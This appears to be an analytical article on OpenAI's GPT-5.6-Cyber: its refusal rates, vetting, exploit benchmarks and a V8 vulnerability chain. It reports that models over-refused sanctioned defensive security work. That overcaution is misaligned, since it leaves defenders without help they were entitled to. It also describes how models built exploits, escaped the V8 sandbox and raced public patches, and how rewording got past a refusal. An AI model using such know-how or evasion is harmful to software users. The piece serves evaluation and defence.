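The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* concluded that the main change was in compliance rather than raw intelligence. That is a fair reading of this test but a less reliable description of the whole model, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at certain tasks, and a refusal test doesn't measure skill at those tasks.

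### What defenders were complaining about

Before OpenAI made this model, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured unwanted refusals across 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All of the prompts came from sanctioned defensive work, and the models it tested refused 12.2% of them. The count included both outright refusals and vague answers that avoided useful detail.

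The refusal rate was much higher for some important jobs. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a job that involves much less attack vocabulary.

The models refused 21.8% of students' prompts that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others. To check whether this was only because students mentioned authorization when asking for something risky, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorization from the same tasks. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements caused many of the refusals. One possible reason is that attackers also pretend to be authorized, so a model may learn to treat the claim as a trick.

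These models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Authorization remains a problem because anyone can claim to have permission, and the model usually has no way to check. Identity checks like Daybreak's reduce the reliance on what the customer types.

By the summer of 2026, professionals were complaining that even verification did not reliably help. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), published two weeks before GPT-5.6-Cyber came out, reported that verified users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes might get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal to the same request on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, explained that refusals to write exploits are a problem for defenders because they can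 hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be practically unreachable or depend on a rare configuration.

Some teams were turning to open models that they could run on their own machines. Chris Thompson, the head of RemoteThreat, thought that restrictive policies were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as the GLM family, which they could use without a supplier's approval. Confidentiality was another reason to use local models. Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said his colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and built exploits on local systems to keep the material under their control. An unreported flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so sending it to somebody else's servers would be a worry even if the cloud model were more permissive.

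The complaints continued after the launch. On 25 August, Bianco (2026) wrote in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models were hampering security teams responding to attacks in real time, while their adversaries had no such constraints. The post appeared on the blog of Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. Cisco is one of OpenAI's approved partners, so the frustration extended beyond the people OpenAI had kept out.

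Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, had early access to the model. He said that fewer unnecessary refusals helped authorized researchers keep up their momentum and spend more time checking what they had found. This is plausible and fits the arithmetic for long jobs, but OpenAI chose the testimonial for its own launch post.

The Next Web called refusals the sector's "standing complaint" and cited an open letter that around 100 security researchers had signed in June. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asked the Trump administration to reverse its restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models. They shared the concern that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, but they were objecting to a government decision that took the models away, so their letter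 is not evidence of how often models refuse.

### Checking the user instead of the request

Training a model to refuse less leaves more of the work of stopping dangerous requests to the people who vet customers and monitor accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks from misuse. OECD's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) also lists the launch in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, citing the reduced refusals. The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it adds little evidence.

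The test results give some idea of how much more OpenAI must rely on vetting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. If a criminal got hold of an approved account and sent 100 requests like those in the test, then at the measured rates Sol through Daybreak Blue would answer two and GPT-5.6-Cyber would answer 95. To keep the number of harmful answers the same, OpenAI could let in only about one forty-eighth as many criminals. The added reliance on vetting is much smaller compared with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would answer about 57, because OpenAI already relied heavily on vetting for that model. These estimates assume that GPT-5.6-Cyber treats a criminal's requests like the ones in the test, which OpenAI has not shown.

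Unlike a trained refusal, which applies to each request regardless of who makes it, an identity check happens before the work begins and cannot rule out later misuse by an approved company's employee. Monitoring can catch some of this misuse, but an attacker who has already received a working exploit can keep it after OpenAI closes the account.

Refusals are a weaker defence than the test makes them look. The test measures how models respond to a set of requests, but a determined attacker can keep rewording a request until something works. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's researchers got past an initial refusal by Anthropic's Fable 5 this way. Attackers can also use open models with the refusals removed. An honest security team inside a large company may have neither the time to keep rewording requests nor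 permission to use such a model.

Vetting also burdens honest users. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the software engineer techtipsy describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic offers a verification programme for such cases, but techtipsy objected to waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention without any guarantee of approval. A more permissive model with similar vetting would not help this engineer much. For a one-line fix, a general model that can recognise ordinary maintenance would be a better remedy.

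Replacing refusals with vetting therefore makes most sense for organisations that regularly do advanced work. They can spread the effort of applying over many jobs, and their requests look so much like attacks that no model could reliably tell them from attacks by wording alone. The industry has been moving in this direction. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, noted that Google prioritised vetted defenders when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, and that Anthropic reorganised its verification programme into three access tiers a week later.

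In November, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer. This made its vetting of customers more important, because each additional customer gets a model that rarely refuses. The launch post gives completion rates, but no figures for how many unsuitable applicants OpenAI had turned away or how much misuse its monitoring had caught.

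## What the capability benchmarks show

GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the four capability tests in OpenAI's launch post and lost to it on the other two, although it is a specialist model and cost two and a half times as much per token at launch. These four tests grade the work itself, whereas the refusal test apparently gave credit for any answer.

| Test | Task | Ranking in August |
|---|---|---|
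| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | GPT-5.6-Cyber ahead of both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Internal zero-day test | Find new flaws in current open-source software, demonstrate the worst they can do and rate their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber ahead of Sol |
| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | Search a project that contains a known flaw and report what turns up | Sol first, GPT-5.6-Cyber second, GPT-5.5-Cyber third |
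| ExploitBench | Turn a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit with more defences switched on | Sol ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber, by less when both had more time |

OpenAI again ran each model at its highest public reasoning level, so the rankings don't show how GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol compare at equal cost.

### ExploitGym: from a known flaw to a working exploit

ExploitGym is the best documented of the four tests because Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) published its full design. Academic researchers designed it. Co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the design, provided access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

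The benchmark has 898 tasks, all based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. That input may only crash the program, and the agent has to get from there to running code of its own choice on the target. The researchers normally hold back the patch, which would show exactly where the mistake is.

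In one of the tasks, those two points were far apart. GPT-5.4 started with five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a debugging build of V8, which has extra internal checks. In the normal build, they produced a harmless error. GPT-5.4 worked out which property of the input mattered and changed the input until the normal build read memory it should not have touched. It then extended this to read any memory in the process, and finally ran the program required to solve the task.

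To score an attempt, the researchers put a newly generated secret, known as a flag, where an agent can read it only by running code with rights it should not have. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the attack used the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. It captured the other 90 in some other way, often through a more useful flaw it had noticed nearby. Those attacks would also serve a real attacker, so the official score understates what an agent could do to a real target.

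Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. For these runs the researchers had switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. This is what happened to GPT-5.5's exploits:

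| Target | Solved with defences off | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 21 |

An ExploitGym score therefore doesn't measure the share of well-protected systems that a model could break into. It also doesn't measure the share of exploitable flaws that a model exploited, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited. The researchers had no finished exploit for many of the tasks, and all of their runs combined, including some that lasted six hours, solved 239 tasks.

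ExploitGym counts a refusal as a failure. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds even though Wang and colleagues had trusted access to it. OpenAI's launch post does not mention how many of Sol's failures were refusals, so some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead could come from attempting tasks that Sol declined.

Longer reasoning could explain another part of the lead. When OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 family, it reported that all three models did much better on ExploitGym when they reasoned more, and GPT-5.6-Cyber reasons more than Sol. Whether a working exploit came from skill, willingness or persistence may not matter to a customer, except that it affects the cost. In the original experiments, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $259 per working exploit when failures are included.

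### Why ExploitGym scores from different months disagree

For its August results, OpenAI ran ExploitGym in what it called a new internal implementation instead of the original set-up. This implementation had hardened, isolated environments and strict monitoring for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had already published ExploitGym scores in June, which Neowin reported, and more followed in the autumn. Bot Mutiny gives the autumn figures for the two cyber models, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure for that model, OpenAI's next flagship after Sol.

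| Model | Wang and colleagues, May | OpenAI, June | OpenAI, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 25.95% | |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | | 39.5% | |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | | | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with reduced refusals | | | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | | | 48.5% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outscored GPT-5.5-Cyber when both ran in the new implementation, although the June and autumn columns show the opposite ranking. If GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% comes from that implementation too, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored less than 32.1% there, at least seven points below its June result. GPT-5.5-Cyber had not become weaker, so the test had presumably become harder or stricter.

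GPT-5.5's score, by contrast, had risen. Its 25.95% in June corresponds to 233 of 898 tasks, nearly twice the 120 that Wang and colleagues counted a month earlier. OpenAI may have counted every captured flag, which would explain most of the difference. More time would also have helped, since GPT-5.5 had reached the two-hour limit on 36% of the tasks. Either way, changing the set-up affected the score as much as changing the model did.

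No whole number of successes out of 898 tasks rounds to the autumn figure of 48.5%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or used a different number of tasks. Readers can reasonably compare scores within a column, but with less confidence in the autumn column, because the figure for Astra comes from a different account.

### Two tests of finding new flaws

OpenAI also built two internal tests in which the model has to find the flaws itself, and GPT-5.6-Cyber won one and lost the other.

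In the zero-day test, OpenAI gives the model the current release of an open-source project and asks for proof-of-concept exploits with the greatest possible impact, along with a technical write-up of its findings. The grade depends on how severe the findings are, how accurately the model rated their severity, and how good the write-up is.

Accurate severity ratings matter because open-source maintainers have to decide which reports to read first. If a model sends a project 40 reports and marks all of them critical when only three are, the maintainers have to sort the reports themselves and may reach the three serious flaws last.

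Because the test uses the current release, the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. OpenAI also has no answer key, so someone has to judge how severe each new flaw is, and OpenAI does not explain in its launch post who did this or how. GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red access outperformed Sol with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI credits the specialised training, which is probably right, but that training could have made the model more skilled, less likely to refuse, or both. Refusals could matter here because a request for the most damaging exploit possible is close to what Sol declines.

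In Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing, the agent gets an open-ended instruction to find vulnerabilities in a project with at least one known flaw. It earns points for finding severe, actionable flaws, whether known or new, for producing a working proof of concept, and for writing a good report. Sol, the general-purpose model, came first, and OpenAI called its result an improvement over GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model.

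OpenAI believes that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. This is plausible, but it is also the explanation most favorable to the model, because it implies that the model is no worse at finding flaws. The zero-day test is slight evidence against it, because OpenAI also graded the write-ups there and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher, though the two tests may give reports different weight. OpenAI could settle the question by scoring the flaws and exploits without the reports, or by having one model rewrite both sets of reports before grading.

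The answer would matter to customers. A thin report is a fault because a maintainer usually has to reproduce a problem before fixing it, but customers can easily work around this by asking for more detail or giving GPT-5.6-Cyber's findings to Sol to write up. Neither step would help if GPT-5.6-Cyber had found fewer flaws.

### ExploitBench and the limit on turns

In ExploitBench, as in ExploitGym, the agent starts with a flaw, here always in V8, and has to build an exploit. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder because the agent gets less information about the flaw and more of the defences stay on. One of these defences is the V8 sandbox, which is designed to confine corrupted data to one region of memory so that it cannot damage the rest of the program. When Wang and colleagues switched on this sandbox and random memory placement, GPT-5.5's V8 exploits fell from 27 to three, which gives an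 idea of how much harder such defences make the task.

An agent works on a task like this in a series of turns. In each turn, it issues a command based on the results so far and gets the output back. It might compile a test program in one turn and run it in the next. ExploitBench normally allows 300 turns. OpenAI ran its own implementation with limits of 300 and 600 turns.

When a benchmark limits turns, a model's score depends on how few turns it needs as well as on its skill. Suppose Sol needs 250 turns to finish an exploit and GPT-5.6-Cyber needs 400. Only Sol would score with a limit of 300, but both would with a limit of 600, so the difference in their scores would disappear even though neither model had changed.

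Sol, with Daybreak Blue access, performed best at 300 turns and used fewer tokens to solve the tasks. The gap narrowed at 600 turns, which is consistent with GPT-5.6-Cyber having run out of turns at the lower limit and with OpenAI's remark that the model reasons at greater length. High token use alone would not exhaust the turn limit, because a model can spend thousands of tokens thinking within a single turn. But a model that tries more approaches and checks each one more carefully will tend to use more tokens and more turns.

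The context window may also have contributed, although OpenAI does not mention it. If each turn added 1,000 tokens to the record, GPT-5.6-Cyber would reach its 272,000-token input limit before turn 300 and have to drop or summarise earlier results. It might then repeat experiments, while Sol would still have plenty of room.

Sol was also a strong baseline on this test. In its announcement of the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI reported that Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with only about a third as many output tokens. Doubling the usual number of turns narrowed the gap, but GPT-5.6-Cyber still had not clearly caught up with Sol, a general model, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically to develop exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber was also more expensive per token. If it used 50% more tokens than Sol to build the same exploit, the exploit would have cost nearly four times as much at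 launch prices.

Epoch AI welcomed ExploitBench and ExploitGym in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* because many older cyber tests were close to their maximum scores and could no longer distinguish between the best models. ExploitBench soon had the same problem when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

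The recent flaws may have been harder to exploit, or Astra may have learned about the older ones in training. Prior exposure to the flaws could also have affected the August scores, but it should not affect the ranking much because Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber have the same knowledge cutoff.

### Outside tests of Sol

No outside evaluator appears to have published a capability test of GPT-5.6-Cyber. The nearest evidence is work on Sol by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security tasks. That work is a fair guide to the abilities GPT-5.6-Cyber started with, though further training can make a model worse at some things as well as better at others.

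Irregular worked with OpenAI and tested Sol without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* judged it only "slightly stronger than GPT-5.5". The company used three sets of tasks:

- FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and devices with their normal defences. Nobody has planted a flaw, and the model gets an objective but no hint about where to look. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges.
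- CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with many stages. Sol solved seven of 11 scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of its attempts on average.
- The Atomic Challenges are short tasks with a single goal. Sol solved all 22 of the medium and hard ones at least once, and so did GPT-5.5.

Sol and GPT-5.5 had almost identical average success rates on the Atomic Challenges. Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts at vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 92% for GPT-5.5, and in 56% of attempts at avoiding detection, compared with 54%. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the new vulnerabilities that Sol found in real products.

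Each of the 19 successes out of 197 was a break-in to a system that people actually use. In a separate example, Irregular told Sol to run code outside a sandboxed environment. Sol searched the software's public source history and found a bug fix that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It identified the fix as a possible patch for a security hole still open in the installed version, and built an exploit chain around that hole. It finished five hours after the merge, and the release containing the fix came out four days later.

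ExploitGym measures roughly this skill, except that Sol also had to recognise that there was a flaw to exploit. A security team could use this skill to identify which fixes need to go out today, while an attacker could use the four days to exploit the flaws.

Sol did worse when the target was well defended or the job was long. Irregular found that it struggled to coordinate whole operations, stay coherent over many steps and make quick decisions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run they completed. As in Irregular's tests, the evaluators had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

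Irregular measured a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. The set had grown since the earlier test, so the rise from 19 to 34 does not show that Sol improved.

It is not known whether the extra training made GPT-5.6-Cyber any better than Sol at attacking a defended network. OpenAI's four August tests do not measure this, because all of them concern flaws in a piece of software. None covers moving through a company's network, analyzing malware or responding to a break-in. This is an awkward omission for a product OpenAI offers for penetration testing and red teaming.

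Early customers reported better work. In OpenAI's launch post, Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps said that the model reasoned more accurately about the constraints on real exploits, and that it had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He did not name the earlier models. If he meant GPT-5.5-Cyber, some of the improvement would have come from Sol.

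### How much the cyber training added

The autumn ExploitGym scores allow a rough estimate of how much cyber training improved the next generation of the model. GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 points more than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built it on GPT-6 Astra, which scored 10.3 points more than GPT-5.6-Cyber when its refusals were reduced. By this estimate, the newer base model accounts for 63% of the gain, and the cyber training accounts for the remaining 6.1 points, or 37%. If each score rests on about 900 tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between two models by a little over two points, so the 6.1-point gain is probably real.

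However, this calculation understates the base model's contribution, because GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% already includes whatever cyber training had added to Sol. If it had added five points, Sol would have scored 27.1% and Astra's lead over Sol would be 15.3 points. Better cyber training would then account for only 1.1 of the 16.4 points between the two cyber models. The 63% is therefore a minimum, provided that GPT-5.6-Cyber still beat Sol in this set-up, as it did in August.

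In June, the cyber version of GPT-5.5 led the ordinary version by about 13.6 points on ExploitGym, more than twice the 6.1 points that separated GPT-6 Cyber from Astra. Cyber training may add less as general models improve. Astra also ran with reduced refusals, which made the autumn comparison fairer to the general model. If the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused some tasks in June, part of the 13.6-point gap would reflect refusals rather than skill.

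Another OpenAI comparison shows a much larger gap. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, while Sol built 166 with the same research tools. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.6-Cyber and Astra. GPT-6 Cyber differs from Sol in having a new base model and specialist training, and the two results cannot show how much each contributed.

Specialist training gave GPT-5.6-Cyber an advantage in some exploit work and in finding and rating serious new flaws. The advantage did not extend to all security work, or even to all exploit development, since Sol scored higher on ExploitBench. The results support OpenAI's modest claims for the model but suggest that its advantage was short-lived. By late November, Daybreak Red included versions of OpenAI's newest general models with fewer refusals, and that version of Astra had outscored GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym,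 the best documented of its August wins. A Red customer would need a reason other than that benchmark to prefer GPT-5.6-Cyber, such as work that Astra still declines to do.

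## What the model found in real software

OpenAI has publicly linked GPT-5.6-Cyber to only one catalogued flaw, a mistake in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that Google fixed in July 2026. Real findings like this avoid some problems with benchmarks, because nobody planted the flaw for a test and Google had its own reasons to check the report before changing Chrome. But OpenAI chose which findings to publish, and readers can't tell from a success how many attempts came before it.

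### Two flaws in V8

V8 is the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. When a piece of code runs often, V8's optimizing compiler translates it into faster machine code. Some of the speed comes from leaving out safety checks that the compiler classifies as unnecessary, which can create a vulnerability if the classification is wrong.

This happened in CVE-2026-15903 (CVE numbers are the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities). According to OpenAI's launch post, the compiler skipped a check when converting values to integers. JavaScript gives unassigned variables the special value "undefined", and the faulty conversion could turn that value into an unexpectedly large number.

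That number became dangerous if the program used it as a position in an array, a numbered list of values. Suppose the array has ten items, and the compiler has removed the check on the position because it calculated that the position would always fall within the array. If the position is actually in the millions, the program reads or overwrites memory far outside the array, where other objects are stored.

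The V8 sandbox, also called the heap sandbox, is meant to contain this kind of damage, so an attacker generally needs another vulnerability to escape it. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found one. A diagram in the launch post shows it in JSPI, a feature that helps JavaScript work with programs compiled to run in the browser as WebAssembly. An attacker who used both flaws could run machine code of their choice.

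That code would still be inside the browser's outer sandbox, which OpenAI's diagram shows as a later stage, so the company is not claiming that the model took over a computer through the browser. The V8 chain still goes further than Sol got in OpenAI's earlier browser tests, where Sol did not complete a chain by itself. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI does not say how much its researchers helped join the two V8 flaws.

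### What Google's records confirm

OpenAI's researchers validated both flaws and reported them privately to Google before publishing any details. MITRE's official catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), and the Chrome release notes by Yip (2026) provide outside confirmation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reports the compiler flaw to Google |
| 15 July | Google reserves the CVE number |
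| 16 July | Google releases the fix in Chrome 150.0.7871.128 |
| 20 July | Google publishes the CVE entry |
| 23 July | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no known exploitation |
| 10 August | OpenAI attributes the finding to GPT-5.6-Cyber |

Google rated the flaw High. CISA scored it 8.8 out of 10 because an attacker would need no account on the victim's machine and would only have to get the victim to open a web page. Google fixed it ten days after it was reported, which is fast but not unusual for Chrome. The other six flaws in the same update, all reported by Google's own staff, took between six and 50 days to fix.

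The release notes confirm that OpenAI found the compiler flaw, but they credit "OpenAI Codex Security (amyb)", the company's code scanner and a username, without naming a model. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6-Cyber found the flaw is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it.

The username's profile in the dbugs vulnerability database, *Amyb*, lists an OpenAI researcher already credited with a V8 compiler flaw that became public in May. Somebody who knew this part of V8 well may therefore have told the model where to look, and a less experienced user might not get the same result.

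OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber for this work after training had finished. Given the report's date, training must have ended by 6 July, a month before OpenAI updated Sol in ChatGPT, so the model was probably built on an earlier version of Sol.

The JSPI flaw is much harder to trace. OpenAI gives no CVE number for it, and CVE-2026-15903 is the only V8 entry among the seven security fixes in that Chrome update. OpenAI also writes in the launch post that Google "fixed the vulnerability", in the singular. Google may have fixed the JSPI flaw in another release, or without assigning it a CVE number. OpenAI's account is the only source for the heap sandbox escape, which is the more impressive half of the case.

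Earlier models had also been useful on V8. In June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had found five exploitable vulnerabilities in the engine, three of them within days of the bugs being introduced. The July finding is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber can contribute to serious browser research, but weak evidence that it can do something its predecessors could not.

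### The flaws that OpenAI has not named

The launch post lists three more groups of findings without naming the products. The Hacker News (2026) repeated two of the claims in August, also without product names. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have identified any of the three products.

| Claim in August | Worst consequence OpenAI describes | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| At least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system | A chain that gives an untrusted app greater rights on the phone | None |
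| Three critical flaws in a popular database | An attacker runs code on the database server from a distance | None |
| More than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel | An ordinary user gains an administrator's rights | None |

OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the names in August, when it was still working with partners and open-source developers on fixes. Saying that a particular database had a critical flaw would have helped attackers look for it. The reason gets weaker with time. Many security researchers publish after 90 days even if the maker has not finished a fix, and 90 days after the launch post was 8 November.

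OpenAI could make its claims easier to check, without naming individual flaws, by saying how many of the more than 400 kernel reports the maintainers had confirmed, how many they had rejected and how many they had fixed. OpenAI says that these flaws "can lead to" greater privileges, but it's unclear whether the model built a working exploit for each one or somebody only judged an exploit to be possible.

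In its June post, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber had identified hundreds of issues in the Linux kernel and automatically produced demonstrations for 32 of them. Twenty-four of the demonstrations gave an ordinary user greater rights, and eight leaked information about the kernel's memory.

### Was the kernel Linux?

Linux is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI had also found flaws in the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels by June. A later report makes Linux seem more likely but doesn't settle the question. On 4 November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system of AI agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws, tested what it found and wrote fixes. In one run, it validated 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user become administrator.

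Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), quoting Axios, attributes those 948 flaws to GPT-6 Cyber, so they should not be credited to GPT-5.6-Cyber. If the kernel in the August claim was Linux, the flaws in that claim probably overlap with the 948, so the two counts should not be added to get a total of more than 1,300.

The autumn findings are still useful for comparison because OpenAI named the products. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) lists the Linux flaws, 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and CVE-2026-111497, a critical flaw in the compression software Brotli. According to Bot Mutiny, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the severity itself and began adding fixes soon after it got the reports. Outsiders can follow up claims like these, but not yet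 the mobile, database and kernel claims about GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, noted that a third of the Linux flaws were being publicly discussed, so other people may already have known about some of them. The word "patched" in that headline is also an overstatement, because OpenAI said that its system had generated patches. A patch protects users only after the maintainers accept it and users install it.

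### What SpecterOps and other users reported

Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps gave the only customer testimonial in OpenAI's launch post. He said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to do over weeks of intermittent effort, and that it kept track of complicated situations better.

The stronger part of the claim is that GPT-5.6-Cyber solved something earlier models had failed to solve. The claim doesn't establish a speed-up from weeks to hours, because intermittent effort is hard to convert into working time. If a researcher had given an earlier model two hours on each of six days over three weeks, that model would have worked for 12 hours, and the new one could have taken longer and still finished in under a day.

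Atkinson did not describe the task, which might have been an exploit for a difficult flaw or a tool for analysing code, so readers can't tell whether it was typical of his team's work. He also did not mention any tasks on which the new model failed. OpenAI says it gave a group of trusted customers early access and that they used its models with "great success", but it does not say how many customers there were or what the others did.

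SpecterOps has a business relationship with OpenAI, which in June displayed the firm's logo among those of security companies working with Daybreak. That doesn't make Atkinson's statement false, and a specialist firm would risk some embarrassment by praising a tool that its clients then found useless. His statement is decent evidence that an expert team found the model valuable on a hard problem, but it doesn't show how often this happens or what a less skilled team should expect.

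No user appears to have published a detailed account of working with GPT-5.6-Cyber since then. The fullest account of OpenAI's cyber models in use covers GPT-5.5-Cyber. It comes from Trail of Bits, a security company that worked on 19 open-source projects with OpenAI's support. OpenAI published the results in *Patch the Planet*.

One of the jobs was to build a fuzzing lab. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. Someone first has to write code that connects the fuzzer to each part of the program that accepts input, then choose inputs likely to reach new code. Engineers at Trail of Bits set the goals and refined the instructions, and GPT-5.5-Cyber did most of the building. The lab took less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that its engineers would normally need at least several weeks to do this by hand.

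The team also built a system that takes a past vulnerability, works out the pattern behind it and searches other code for the same mistake. Other AI agents then try to reject each result as a false alarm or a duplicate, and engineers check whatever is left. In another experiment, the team sent the same inputs to several programs that implement the same standard. A program that behaved differently from the rest might contain a bug.

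This account is more useful than Atkinson's because it describes the work, including what people did. However, Trail of Bits had OpenAI's support, and the figure of several weeks is an estimate, since no second team built the same lab without AI for comparison. GPT-5.6-Cyber can probably do similar work, but OpenAI has not published an equivalent account for it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

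OpenAI acknowledged in June that the main bottleneck for defenders had become fixing flaws rather than finding them. Every report takes time to review, even if it is wrong. Suppose the maintainers of a kernel receive 400 reports and need three hours for each one to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and check a fix. That is 1,200 hours of work, or 30 weeks for one person working full time.

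Large companies can fix vulnerabilities in large numbers. According to Google Chrome (2026), the first stable release of Chrome 150 contained 433 security fixes. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Releases Patch for Multiple Critical Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026), published on 21 July, reports Google's statement that it had fixed more than 1,400 Chrome vulnerabilities since April. That total includes the V8 compiler flaw and works out to roughly a dozen fixes a day.

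Most open-source projects have far fewer staff than Google. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. An AI company can send such a project reports much faster than its developers can read them.

Even Linux, which has far more contributors than most projects, was struggling by autumn. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that maintainers could barely keep up and that senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman had shared a graph of the steep rise in the kernel's CVE numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that maintainers called themselves "completely overwhelmed".

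The Linux team normally assigns a CVE number once a fix exists, so these counts show that maintainers are fixing many bugs, not how many reports are still waiting. The team also assigns numbers to many bugs that only might affect security, so the kernel surely does not have 2,000 new serious holes in each release.

OpenAI's own figures have a similar gap, since the company did not say how many findings Codex Security had in total. It reported that users had manually marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that the system had automatically classed over 500,000 more as fixed. Without the total, the figures do not show what share of the findings was fixed.

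The Trail of Bits project comes a little closer to providing a fix rate. An initial five-day sprint turned up hundreds of issues and led to dozens of patches that maintainers merged into their code. Five days is a short time, so other issues may have been fixed soon afterward, and some may have turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has published no count of fixes for the flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found outside Chrome.

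### Patches and help for maintainers

OpenAI has responded to the backlog partly by having its models write the fixes. Codex Security can check which existing reports are real and draft a patch for each. The November Linux system also generated a patch for each of the 948 flaws it found. This should save maintainers time, because reviewing a good patch is usually quicker than writing one. A bad patch can take more time than it saves, especially if it stops the demonstration from working but leaves the underlying mistake in place.

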